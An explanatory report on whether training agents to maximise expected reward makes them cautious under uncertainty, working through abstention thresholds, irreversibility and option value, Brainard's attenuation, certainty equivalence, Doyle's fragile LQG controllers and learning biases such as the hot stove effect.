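# Does reinforcement learning on expected reward make AI systems cautious under uncertainty?

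## What do expected reward, uncertainty and caution mean here?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and adjusts itself to collect more. There is a reasonable argument that an agent trained this way will learn to be careful when it is unsure, even though caution isn't part of the definition.

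*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that looks at pictures of handwritten digits and picks one of eleven actions. Ten actions are the labels 0 to 9, which earn a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The eleventh amounts to asking for help and always earns 0.25. The agent trains on 60,000 digits and is then shown a picture of a boot.

The cautious choice is to ask for help. One might expect training to produce that choice without a written rule about being careful, because training pushes the agent towards whatever earns more reward. If the agent's best guess is right with probability *p*, guessing earns *p* on average and asking earns 0.25, so asking is better whenever *p* is below 0.25. With ten labels that all look equally likely, a guess earns 0.1 on average, which is 0.15 less than asking.

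The argument is weak where it relies on training, because every training picture was a digit. A network that reads digits well earns nearly 1 per picture by labelling them, so asking was almost never the better action during training. In the experiment, conventionally trained networks mostly guessed at pictures of clothes. Whether the argument still holds depends on what "expected reward", "uncertainty" and "caution" mean, and people use all three terms loosely.

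### The standard objective

The environment is everything the agent deals with. For the digit reader, it is the supply of pictures and the rule that assigns rewards; for a self-driving car, it is the road, the traffic and the weather. A state is the condition of the environment at one moment, an action is what the agent does in that state, and the reward is the number it receives afterwards. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Most of the theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action.

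The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach is worth 0.86 at the start, and one that takes 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching the reward sooner. When γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, as in the digit task.

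The standard objective is the average return. Write *M* for the environment and π for the policy:

$$J_M(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots \mid \pi, M\,\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over the random events in *M* and any randomness in the policy's choices. This average is usually called the "expected reward", and the goal of training is to find the policy that makes it as high as possible.

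Expected reward is an average over what can happen in one given environment, *M*, weighted by *M*'s own probabilities. It doesn't account for the possibility that the agent is in a different environment. The learning algorithm doesn't need to know *M*'s probabilities, since it can estimate the average from experience, and *M* is whatever environment that experience comes from.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

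Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the environment that remains even when its probabilities are known. Suppose a self-driving car earns reward for progress and loses some for collisions. It has driven an icy bend hundreds of times in winter, and its model correctly gives a one-in-fifty chance of skidding there at a certain speed. The car still can't predict whether it will skid on the next pass. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, give a milder example, in which a car repeatedly accelerates with the same force and reaches a slightly different speed each time.

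Model uncertainty is ignorance of which environment the agent is in, and more data could reduce it. The car faces it further on, when it can't tell whether the road surface is dry tarmac, wet leaves or ice. It has driven on all three and would handle any of them well if it knew which one it was on. Braking lightly might be enough to find out. In the example that Badings and colleagues use, a car's mass is somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, and somebody could weigh it. They see no logical justification for putting probabilities on the possible masses until there is some information about which are likelier, and this matters for much of the theory.

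Then the car encounters snow for the first time. In this example from Mohammedalamen and colleagues, snow makes the road both more dangerous and unfamiliar. The problem is no longer telling which familiar surface the car is on, since snow isn't one of them. Uncertainty that arises because a situation is unlike those in the training data is called distributional uncertainty, and the snowy road is an out-of-distribution input. The network will still output a steering angle and a speed for it.

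Finally, suppose the designers' reward counts progress and collisions but not whether pedestrians feel safe. A car then loses no reward for passing people at arm's length. Specification uncertainty is doubt about whether the reward expresses what the designers want. The reward used in training is called the proxy reward because it stands in for what they want. More driving doesn't reduce this uncertainty, since the same faulty rule scores every kilometre. The doubt normally belongs to the designers. In the standard set-up, the agent takes the reward as given, and the objective has no term for the chance that it is wrong.

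How much each kind of uncertainty matters depends on the task. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes driving systems as nearly deterministic, with most of the uncertainty due to missing information about the environment. If that is right, the icy bend with its known odds is the least typical of the four cases.

Other authors usually divide uncertainty into only two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic, and "epistemic" then covers almost everything that comes from not knowing. Badings and colleagues use the word for the car nobody has weighed. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) also uses it for test environments very different from the training ones, as in the snowfall case. *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) likewise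 treats a shift in the data as a source of epistemic uncertainty.

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, thought it was a mistake to treat the mismatch between training and test data as part of either model uncertainty or noise in the data, as earlier methods had. They gave it its own category because the right response may depend on where the uncertainty comes from. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) still presents the split between model uncertainty and data noise as the general rule, with a separate distributional category that only some approaches add.

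Other works use different terms. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies every hazard as epistemic at first, because an untrained agent has learned nothing, and also classifies a hazard as aleatoric if chance remains after learning. *Weight a moment* (Zaghw, Dayan and Antonov, 2026) uses the terms "objective" and "subjective, or epistemic" uncertainty. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) counts uncertainty about the reward function as epistemic, along with uncertainty about state transitions. But this is uncertainty about which rewards the environment gives, and an agent could predict those exactly while its designers were rewarding the wrong thing.

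The finer division is useful because the kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. Another thousand hours on familiar roads will reduce the car's model uncertainty but won't prepare it any better for snow.

### Averaging over chance is different from penalising it

Standard training accounts for aleatoric uncertainty but does not guard against it. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) describes expected return as "a risk-neutral objective that averages over the aleatoric uncertainty" and says that it does not explicitly account for epistemic uncertainty. A risk-neutral objective depends only on the average outcome, not on how widely outcomes vary.

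Suppose an agent can take two routes to the same town, one that always gives a reward of 10 and one that gives 20 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 10, so the standard objective scores them equally, and an agent trained on it has no reason to prefer the steady route.

Such an agent does respond to a lower average reward. If a skid reduces reward by 100 and happens once in fifty passes, skidding on the icy bend reduces reward by an average of 2 per pass. The agent will slow down if that prevents the skids and the lost time reduces reward by less than 2. If the lost time would reduce reward by 3, it will keep its speed. The same calculation leads to both choices, though the first looks prudent and the second reckless.

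The common algorithms don't separately track the spread of returns either. Charpentier and colleagues note that the deep Q-network, a widely used method, learns to output a single estimated average return for each action, with no estimate of how uncertain that average is.

### What counts as caution

From here on, cautious behaviour means moving towards a safer, reversible or fallback action as uncertainty rises, all else being equal. A fallback action is an option with a known, modest result, such as stopping, abstaining or asking for help. "Conservative" means the same as cautious.

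This definition is wider than the one Mohammedalamen and colleagues adopt. They start from ordinary human habits, such as seeking oversight when it is available and preferring situations where mistakes do less harm, and they define caution as risk aversion in the face of epistemic uncertainty. They deliberately exclude aversion to randomness in outcomes. Their definition doesn't suit this report because it makes aversion part of the meaning of caution. A risk-neutral digit reader that asks for help because 0.25 is a higher expected reward than 0.1 isn't averse to anything, yet it does what one would want a careful agent to do. The argument under examination is about agents like this, so the definition has to be about behaviour.

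Risk aversion in the strict sense is a willingness to accept a lower average outcome in exchange for a smaller spread of outcomes or a better worst case. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with transparent boxes of coloured marbles. The player picks a box and receives a payoff that depends on the colour drawn. One box always pays zero, while the other pays zero on average but can produce a win or a loss. A risk-neutral player has no preference between them, but a risk-averse player takes the certain zero, even though the player can see the odds and has nothing more to learn about them.

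In another round of the game, one box contains blue marbles whose payoff the player doesn't know. A player who avoids the box for that reason is ambiguity-averse, meaning it prefers options with known probabilities to those with unknown ones. A player who assumes that each blue marble is equally likely to pay −1, 0 or +1 calculates an average payoff of zero, and again has no preference.

How often an agent plays safe doesn't show whether it is cautious, because timid or unskilled agents can also play safe often. A digit reader that asks for help on half of all pictures, whether sharp or smudged, is timid, because its rate of asking doesn't depend on what it can read. A car may crawl through snow only because it never learned to drive faster anywhere. A digit reader with poor skills can still be cautious if it asks for help on the pictures it is likely to get wrong, even if there are many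 of them.

Hence the test: does the action shift towards the fallback as uncertainty alone rises? To apply it, one keeps the payoffs and the agent's abilities fixed and varies only how well the agent can tell what will happen. With the digit reader this is simple enough. Smudge the pictures by degrees and plot how often it asks. A cautious agent's line climbs, a timid agent's line is flat and high, and a reckless agent's line is flat near zero. (A test for risk aversion would be different: hold the average payoff fixed and widen the spread.)

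Outside the laboratory, other things usually change when uncertainty increases. A car that slows down in snow may be responding only to the loss of grip, which it can detect through its wheels, and not to the unfamiliar appearance of a white road. To tell which, one would have to change the road's appearance without changing its grip, for example by painting dry tarmac white.

Uncertainty can also shift an agent away from the fallback, if the agent stands to gain from learning something. Charpentier and colleagues regard regions of high epistemic uncertainty as promising places for an agent to explore during training, and Luis and colleagues design their agent to seek out such regions when rewards are rare.

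Even a deliberately careful decision rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will pass the test. In a 2021 draft of their paper, Mohammedalamen and colleagues warn against equating cautious behaviour with robustness to epistemic uncertainty, because the agent's behaviour depends on what its uncertainty looks like. For example, an agent that plans for the worst case it can imagine will still answer 6 if it is quite sure that the boot is a 6.

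### The claim, strong and weak

The strongest form of the claim is that training on expected reward makes a policy cautious under all four kinds of uncertainty, because careless actions reduce reward. The policy would be cautious in both familiar and new situations, without any addition to the reward or the algorithm.

Grau-Moya and colleagues come closest to saying it, and they stop well short. They report that agents with memory, trained across many environments, end up Bayes-optimal. A Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward given a stated probability distribution over possible environments, so that it maximises

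$$J(\pi)=\sum_{M} p(M)\,J_M(\pi)$$

where *p*(*M*) is the probability of being in environment *M*. On their account this comes out of the optimisation by itself, and no engineer has to build it in. That is a strong statement about model uncertainty. But the same paper calls such agents risk-neutral and ambiguity-neutral, and its purpose is to alter the training so that agents do respond to gaps in their knowledge.

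Murphy is even more guarded. He writes that policies with memory typically won't plan to gather information because they don't explicitly represent uncertainty, although such behaviour can arise when an agent trains across many tasks. Mohammedalamen and colleagues reject the strong claim in the case of the first snowfall. They write that slowing down would be a good response, but that current learning algorithms don't learn to do this. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) briefly surveys a line of work on designing agents to act cautiously when uncertain.

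The weakest form of the claim is hard to dispute. A policy will take the fallback in a given kind of uncertain situation if such situations came up often in training, the agent's observations gave some sign of the uncertainty, the fallback earned more on average than carrying on, and training ran well enough and long enough for the agent to learn this. This is little more than a description of maximising an average. Badly smudged digits can meet all of these conditions if the training set has enough of them. The boot does not meet the first, because no picture like it came up in training.

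## When does an agent that knows the odds act cautiously?

The digit reader misread the boot because nothing in its training looked like a boot. This section sets that problem aside and assumes an agent that knows the correct probability of every outcome, though not which outcome will occur, and follows a policy that earns the highest expected reward. These assumptions are the most favorable to the claim that careless actions reduce reward, and the claim holds in several common situations. In these, the agent plays safe when it is unsure, and a few lines of algebra show how safe.

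### When a mistake costs more than a right answer earns

An agent faces a question. It earns 1 for a right answer, loses *L* for a wrong one, and gets *b* if it abstains. If its answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. That is more than *b* only when

$$p>\frac{b+L}{1+L}$$

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining earns nothing. The threshold for answering is then 80%. An agent with a 90% chance of being right expects to earn 0.5 by answering, so it answers. At 70% it expects to lose 0.5, so it abstains. Only the agent's chance of being right differs between the two cases, so this is caution by the earlier definition.

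The digit reader's threshold of 0.25 is the case *L* = 0 and *b* = 0.25. It answers when it has a 30% chance of reading a picture correctly, even though the answer will usually be wrong. If asking earns nothing, the threshold falls to zero and the agent should always guess, however smudged the pictures are. This agent may read digits and estimate its own chances of success exactly as well as the one that abstains below 80%.

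Raising *L*, the penalty for a mistake, makes the agent more careful without limit. The chance of error that it will tolerate is (1 − *b*)/(1 + *L*), where *b* is the reward for abstaining or asking for help, so with *b* = 0 and *L* = 99 it answers only if it is at least 99% sure. Penalizing requests for help makes the agent less careful. If the penalty for a mistake is 1 and abstaining scores 0, the agent answers when it is at least 50% sure. If each request for help is instead penalized by 0.5, because it takes up a supervisor's time, the agent answers when it is only 25% sure. And if asking earns as much as a right answer, the agent can do no better than to be timid and ask about everything.

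Even very rare disasters can make the agent cautious, provided the reward includes them at full size. As with the skids on the icy bend, only the average loss matters. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing 20,000 is an average loss of 2 per trip, which is enough to make the agent avoid a shortcut that earns 1.

The same threshold applies to language models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) observes that under right-or-wrong grading, the optimal policy is never to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) pairs a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer with a confidence threshold of 0.9. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), each fixed penalty gives only one trade-off between accuracy and the share of questions answered.

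### When an act is irreversible

Now suppose an agent can take an irreversible action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −8. Acting at once is worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 on average, so an agent that compared acting only with doing nothing would go ahead.

But the agent may be able to wait one step, find out which case it is in, and act only if it would gain. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4. The agent gives up a tenth of the possible gain but avoids all of the possible loss, so it waits, even though acting immediately has a positive expected reward.

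Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open its option value. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness area when development is permanent, the benefits of preservation are uncertain, and people will know more about those benefits later. Earlier work had explained option value by risk aversion, but Arrow and Fisher found a reason to hold back from development even when the decision-maker is risk-neutral. Their argument is therefore relevant to agents that maximize expected reward.

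Small changes to the example show what the result depends on. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest as it was.

| Case | Act now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.8 | 5.4 | Wait |
| Waiting costs 3 | 2.8 | 2.4 | Act |
| The agent learns nothing by waiting | 2.8 | 2.52 | Act |
| The agent can undo a bad act, at a total cost of 1 | 5.6 | 5.4 | Act |
| The discount factor is 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | Act |

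An agent has reason to wait only if waiting produces information. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Irreversibility matters just as much, because an agent that could act, discover the mistake and undo it at a loss of 1 would have no reason to hold back. An agent with a low discount factor is rash because it gives the future so little weight that good news later is worth less to it than a gamble now.

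In the original example, the agent acts at once only if its probability of success is above 8/9, or about 89%. With a penalty of 3 for waiting, the threshold is 5/9, or about 56%, so the agent's 60% chance is enough. At 50% the same agent would accept the penalty and wait, and below about 33% it would neither act nor wait. So the agent moves towards the safer option as its chance of success falls.

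The option to wait can also make a risk-neutral agent respond to the spread of outcomes. If the odds stay at 60:40 but the outcomes are +20 and −23, acting is still worth 2.8 on average, while waiting is now worth 10.8. If the outcomes are +4 and +1, the average is the same, but no news could change the agent's decision, so waiting only delays the reward. The agent therefore pauses before the wide gamble and takes the narrow one at once, because information is worth more when the outcomes are further apart. An observer might mistake this for a dislike of risk.

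There are two common ways to measure the benefit. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes the quasi-option value, which grew out of Arrow and Fisher's work, from the option value that the economists Dixit and Pindyck developed for investments. In the example, learning raises the value of waiting from 2.52 to 5.4, so the quasi-option value is 2.88. The Dixit–Pindyck value compares waiting with acting now, and is 2.6. The distinction matters because learning can have a positive value that is too small to justify the delay. With a waiting cost of 3, the quasi-option value is still 2.88, but acting at once is the better choice.

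All of this assumes that the agent can still act later. If the opportunity disappears after one step, inaction is irreversible and waiting gains nothing, so the agent should act at once despite a 40% chance of losing 8. Similarly, a doctor who delays treatment until a test result arrives may keep other options open, but the patient may die in the meantime.

### When an action has an uncertain effect

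In many tasks the agent chooses how strongly to act, such as how far to turn a wheel or how much to change an interest rate, but is unsure how large the effect will be. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed that the best policy then differs significantly from the best policy under certainty.

Let the agent aim for a target *T*. It picks an action of size *a*, and each unit of action has an effect *k*, so the result is *ka*. The agent doesn't know *k* in advance, but it knows that *k* has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The penalty is the square of the miss. On average this is

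$$\mathbb{E}\big[(ka-T)^2\big]=(ma-T)^2+s^2a^2$$

The term (*ma* − *T*)² is the squared average miss, and a stronger action shrinks it until the average result reaches the target. The term *s*²*a*² is the variance of the result, and it grows with the square of the action, because a stronger action multiplies the agent's error about *k*. To find the best trade-off, set the derivative with respect to *a* to zero:

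$$2m(ma-T)+2s^2a=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad a^*=\frac{mT}{m^2+s^2}$$

With *m* = *T* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, the best action is 0.8. An action of 1 would hit the target on average, but its expected penalty is 0.25. An action of 0.8 falls short by 0.2 on average, but its expected penalty is lower, at 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, so the agent aims short. If *s* rises to 1, the best action falls to 0.5, and if *s* rises to 2, it falls to 0.2. The average effect and the target stay fixed, so the best action changes only because of the uncertainty.

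Central bankers took this result seriously. Reinhart (2003), in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, calls it Brainard's principle of attenuation. Under this principle, a bank that is unsure how strongly its instrument affects spending should move it less. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) reports that Alan Blinder, speaking as a central banker, said the conservative approach is to work out the right response while ignoring uncertainty, "and then do less". *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the analysis from one decision to a series and finds that gradual adjustment is optimal.

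In *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019) accept the advice as wise for policy-making in general but argue that it biases a central bank towards too much caution.

A simpler problem is that doing less isn't always safer. Suppose a car must lose 20 km/h to avoid hitting the lorry in front, but is unsure how well its brakes will grip the road. Squared error treats losing too much speed as just as bad as losing too little. If the standard deviation of the brakes' effect is half its mean, Brainard's formula has the car aim to lose only 16 km/h. Uncertainty about the brakes makes the car brake more gently, which isn't careful in this situation. The remedy is to set payoffs that make a collision much worse than a needlessly hard stop, so that uncertainty about the brakes becomes a reason to brake harder.

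The formula also assumes that errors about *k* are unrelated to other disturbances to the result. Suppose the result includes an added disturbance *u*, which has mean zero and covariance *c* with *k*. The best action becomes (*mT* − *c*)/(*m*² + *s*²). In the example, a covariance of −0.25 brings the action back from 0.8 to 1, and −0.5 raises it to 1.2. When the covariance is negative, the action offsets part of the disturbance, so the agent has a reason to act more strongly than it would under certainty.

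### A risk-neutral agent takes the gamble

So far the agent has been cautious only when caution increased its average reward. If caution lowers the average even slightly, the agent takes the risk. For example, given a choice between a sure reward of 1 and a coin toss that pays 2.1 or nothing, it takes the toss, because the toss pays 1.05 on average. It would make the same choice if all the rewards were a million times larger.

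A single toss for small stakes does little harm. Suppose instead that the agent starts with 1 and stakes everything it has on each of ten tosses. Each win multiplies its holding by 2.1, and any loss leaves it with nothing. This strategy gives the highest possible average final holding, 1.63, compared with 1 if the agent refuses to play. But the agent has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of ending up with nothing. The whole average comes from the single sequence of ten wins, which leaves it with about 1,668.

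Grau-Moya and colleagues describe two ways to make the agent averse to risk. The first adds β times the variance to the average reward. With β = −1, the single coin toss is worth 1.05 − 1.10 = −0.05, so the agent takes the guaranteed 1. The second still uses the average but first applies a concave function to the outcomes. If the designers reward the agent with the square root of its winnings, the toss yields 0.72 on average, less than the 1 from the sure option.

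An agent that maximises expected reward can still be risk-averse about the outcomes people care about, depending on how its reward rises with those outcomes. For example, an agent whose reward is the square root of its winnings is risk-averse about the winnings, while one whose reward is proportional to money or kilometres driven is risk-neutral about that quantity.

### Noise that leaves the action unchanged

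Brainard's agent held back because its own action made the uncertainty larger. Change only that detail. Let each unit of action have a known effect *m*, and let the noise *u*, with mean zero and variance σ², simply add to the result. The expected penalty is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(ma+u-T)^2\big]=(ma-T)^2+\sigma^2$$

The agent can't change σ², so the best action is *T*/*m* however large the noise is. With *m* = *T* = 1, raising σ from 0.5 to 5 makes the result much harder to predict and raises the expected penalty from 0.25 to 25, but the best action is still 1.

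Economists call this certainty equivalence, because the agent acts as if its best guess were certain. Herbert Simon and Henri Theil established it in the 1950s for problems with linear dynamics, a quadratic loss and additive noise, including problems with many steps. The San Francisco Fed's *Uncertainty and Monetary Policy* applies the idea to the natural rate, a benchmark that the central bank can't observe directly. If the bank follows certainty equivalence and its best guess is 4.5%, it acts as if the rate were 4.5%, whether the true value lies in a narrow band or could be anywhere between 2% and 7%.

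This is administratively convenient because the staff can prepare their best forecasts before the committee decides what to do about them. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty*, academic studies often assume that policy-makers act as if they were certain, which relies on their uncertainty taking only one particular form. The form matters because, in the two formulas above, uncertainty that multiplies the action makes the agent hold back, while uncertainty that adds to the result doesn't change what the agent does.

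The symmetry of the penalty also matters. Suppose the noise is still additive, but the agent loses 4 for each unit by which it overshoots the target and 1 for each unit by which it falls short. The best action then overshoots one time in five. If the noise is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and +0.5, the agent should aim for 0.7 instead of 1. If the range widens to between −1 and +1, it should aim for 0.4. The agent leaves more room as the noise grows, for the same reason that a loss of 4 made the question-answering agent answer only when it was at least 80% confident.

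So additive noise can produce caution, but not when the penalty is the same for errors in either direction. Squared error is such a penalty, and it is very common in economics and engineering.

### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed safety margin

Engineers have a large theory of systems that minimise average cost, which is the same as maximising average reward if cost is treated as negative reward. Their standard problem is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, in which the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic, the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), and the controller sees only noisy measurements. The optimal controller again follows certainty equivalence, meaning that it estimates the system's state from the measurements and then acts as if the estimate were correct.

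Such a controller is optimal for its designers' model of the system. Engineers also want to know how wrong that model can be before the system becomes unstable, meaning that small deviations grow instead of dying out. One measure is the gain margin, the range of factors by which the real effect of the controller's actions can differ from the modelled effect while the system stays stable.

A controller that sees the full state without noise has a generous margin, meaning that the system will still settle down when the controller's actions have much more or less effect than expected. *Control System Design* (Bernhardsson and Åström) gives the range as one half to infinity times the expected effect, under a standard condition on the cost. Whether controllers with noisy measurements had any comparable guarantee was an open question until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed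 that they have none.

Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables and one control. Let *g* be the real effect of an action divided by its modelled effect, so that *g* = 1 if the model is right. Let *q* be the weight that the cost puts on deviations, and σ here the strength of the random disturbances. For the system to be stable, *g* must satisfy

$$g<1+\frac{1}{df},\qquad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma},\quad f=2+\sqrt{4+q}$$

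With *q* = σ = 1, the product *df* is about 17.9, and the system becomes unstable if the actions are 5.6% stronger than the model predicts. This upper margin shrinks toward zero as *q* or σ increases. Decreasing them widens it only slightly, because *d* and *f* are always greater than 4, so the margin stays below 6.25%.

Increasing *q*, the penalty for deviations, makes the controller respond more forcefully, and these responses depend on the model being almost exactly right. This is surprising because a larger penalty for errors made the question-answering agent more careful.

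Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, turned Doyle's example into a reinforcement-learning task. Their policy had four adjustable numbers. They started from 30,000 random settings, adjusted each in 100 steps toward higher expected reward, and kept the best. Its penalty (negative reward) was about 8% above the theoretical minimum. The system became unstable if actions were 1.1% stronger or 3.7% weaker than in training. The optimal controller was more fragile, tolerating an increase of only 0.07% and a decrease of about 2%. Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from trials, so a shortage of experience doesn't explain the fragility.

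In Doyle's example, adding more random disturbance during training makes the margins smaller. Randomly varying the strength of the actions, by up to 10, 20, 30 or 40% in different runs, made them larger. The margins widened as the variation increased, but performance worsened. The same method gave the same trade-off on a simplified model of a flexible aircraft. These are only two simulated examples, and Venkataraman and Seiler leave the theory to future work. But the pattern fits Brainard's calculation, since the policy allowed for uncertainty about the effect of its own actions once that uncertainty was part of the average it was maximising.

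Doyle showed that such controllers have no guaranteed margin, which doesn't mean that every one is fragile. Engineers can check each design's margin and have methods for restoring it. The usual alternative is robust control, in which engineers design a controller for a whole set of possible models. *Generalizable Output Feedback Optimal Control via Transformers Without Explicit State Estimation* (2026) points out that these designs can be overly conservative if the set is large.

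Still, his result limits what one can infer from good average performance. A policy can earn nearly optimal average reward in training while being one or two per cent away from instability, and that average does not reveal how close it is. *The driver and the engineer*, a paper Doyle wrote with Bernat, Chen and others, contrasts reinforcement learning's emphasis on expected performance with robust control's emphasis on model error and worst cases. In one of the paper's experiments, a program estimated a simple but hard-to-control system from data and computed the best controller for its estimate. While data were scarce, the controllers that looked best on the estimated model were often the worst on the real system, and many were unstable.

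A learner can get closer to the true model by collecting more data, but fragile systems need a great deal of it. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound on the performance lost when a controller is learned from a fixed set of recordings, whatever the algorithm. The bound is high for variants of Doyle's example. Giving the policy a longer history of measurements, a common remedy in reinforcement learning, doesn't avoid the bound.

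So even an agent that knows the odds is cautious only if the payoffs favour caution and its choice of action can change how the uncertainty affects the outcome. These payoffs are the ones in the reward, which may differ from the harm that people suffer. Suppose a wrong answer does someone 4 units of damage, but the designers leave that damage out of the reward and give nothing for abstaining. The agent's threshold for answering is then zero instead of 0.8, so it will guess every time, even when it knows that it is probably wrong.

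## Does learning by trial and error make an agent cautious?

The agents in the previous section knew the odds. A risk-neutral agent that knows the odds has no preference between a sure 10 and a coin toss for 20 or nothing. Most agents have to learn the odds by trying things, and their choices determine which estimates improve. This can leave an agent with a lasting preference for the sure 10, or for the toss, even though the two are equally good under its objective.

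### How one bad experience can last

A cat that burns itself on a hot stove may avoid every stove afterwards, including cold ones. It then won't learn that cold stoves are safe, because it would have to sit on one to find out.

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes the same pattern in people and organisations and calls it the hot stove effect. A learner tends to repeat whatever has worked, so if an option does badly at first through bad luck, the learner tries it less, gets less evidence about it, and keeps the low estimate. When early good luck makes the estimate too high, the learner keeps trying the option and later results correct the error. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) extends the theory to learners that sample a disappointing option less often but don't avoid it altogether.

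The effect falls mainly on new options and those whose results vary, because a steady option can't have an unlucky start. Denrell and March argue that people may therefore look risk-averse or resistant to change simply because they have learned from experience. The bias is weaker in learners who learn more slowly, learn less precisely or remember less of what they learned, but they also stay longer with options that really are bad.

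*Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (Niv, Joel and colleagues, 2002) produced the effect in simulated bumblebees. Each bee made 100 flights over a field of blue and yellow flowers, and its small neural network learned from the nectar the bee found. A genetic algorithm, which breeds from the most successful individuals and adds random changes, tuned the learning rule over 500 generations, with success measured only by average nectar. In one version, every flower of one colour held 0.8 microlitres and every flower of the other held 0.3, so the bees evolved without ever facing a gamble. The two colours swapped yields partway through each bee's life, which made fast learning valuable.

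The researchers then gave these bees a new choice. Flowers of one colour always held 0.5 microlitres, while half the flowers of the other colour held 1 microlitre and the rest were empty. The averages were equal, but the bees clearly preferred the flowers that always held the same amount.

The reason lies in how a bee updates its expectations. In a simplified version of the learning rule, if a bee expects *W* from a colour and receives *R*, its new expectation is

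$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\eta\,(R-W)$$

where η (eta) is the learning rate. The evolved rates were about 0.8. At that rate, a bee that expects 0.5 from the variable flowers and finds one empty lowers its expectation to 0.1. It then goes to the steady flowers, which teach it nothing about the other colour. If it strays back and finds a full flower, its expectation jumps to 0.82, but the next empty flower brings it down to 0.16. Good impressions therefore last for a visit or two, while bad ones last until the bee happens to stray.

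Niv and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the simulated bee chooses, it makes fewer than half its visits to the variable flowers at every learning rate above zero. The share falls as the learning rate rises. Real bumblebees behave similarly. In an earlier experiment, they made about 85% of their visits to flowers that always held 2 microlitres, although the other flowers held the same amount on average (a third held 6 microlitres and the rest held none). The usual explanation is that each extra drop is worth less to the bee, as with the square-root reward in the previous section. But the simulated bees avoided the variable flowers without any such curve in their reward. An observer therefore can't infer a dislike of risk from the choices alone, though the simulation doesn't show which explanation is right for real bees.

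### A simple algorithm that comes to prefer the sure thing

The same effect appears in epsilon-greedy, one of the simplest learning algorithms. The algorithm records the average reward from each action so far. In most rounds it takes the action with the highest average, but with a small probability ε (epsilon) it explores by picking an action at random.

Haupt and Narayanan (2022) proved in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* that the probability of epsilon-greedy taking the least risky action can approach 1. The theorem has three conditions. The probability of exploring must fall to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite (ε = 1/*t* in round *t* is slow enough). One action must always pay the same amount, and no other action may have a higher average payoff. The payoffs of the other actions must follow continuous distributions that are symmetric around their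 averages. The proof also covers the easiest example, a payoff of +1 or −1 with equal probability.

Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0, and lever B gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let *S* be the agent's total reward from B so far. Since A's average is always 0, B looks better when *S* is positive and worse when *S* is negative. With ε = 0.1, the agent pulls the better-looking lever in the 90% of rounds when it isn't exploring, and in half of the rest. It therefore pulls B 95% of the time when *S* is positive and 5% of the time when *S* is negative. If *S* is zero, it chooses at random.

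Each pull of B moves *S* up or down by 1 with equal probability, so the lever is fair. But when *S* is +1, the agent pulls B again almost at once, and that pull has an even chance of cancelling the gain. When *S* is −1, the agent waits 20 rounds on average before it pulls B again. *S* therefore changes quickly above zero and slowly below it, so late in the run it is probably below zero.

How strong this is depends on ε. If exploration stays constant, the long-run probability that *S* is positive is

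$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}}{\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}+\sqrt{1-\varepsilon/2}}$$

With ε = 0.1 this is 19%, and the agent pulls B in about 22% of rounds. It pulls B in about 7% of rounds with ε = 0.01 and about 2% with ε = 0.001. In the theorem, ε goes to zero, and so does B's share of the pulls.

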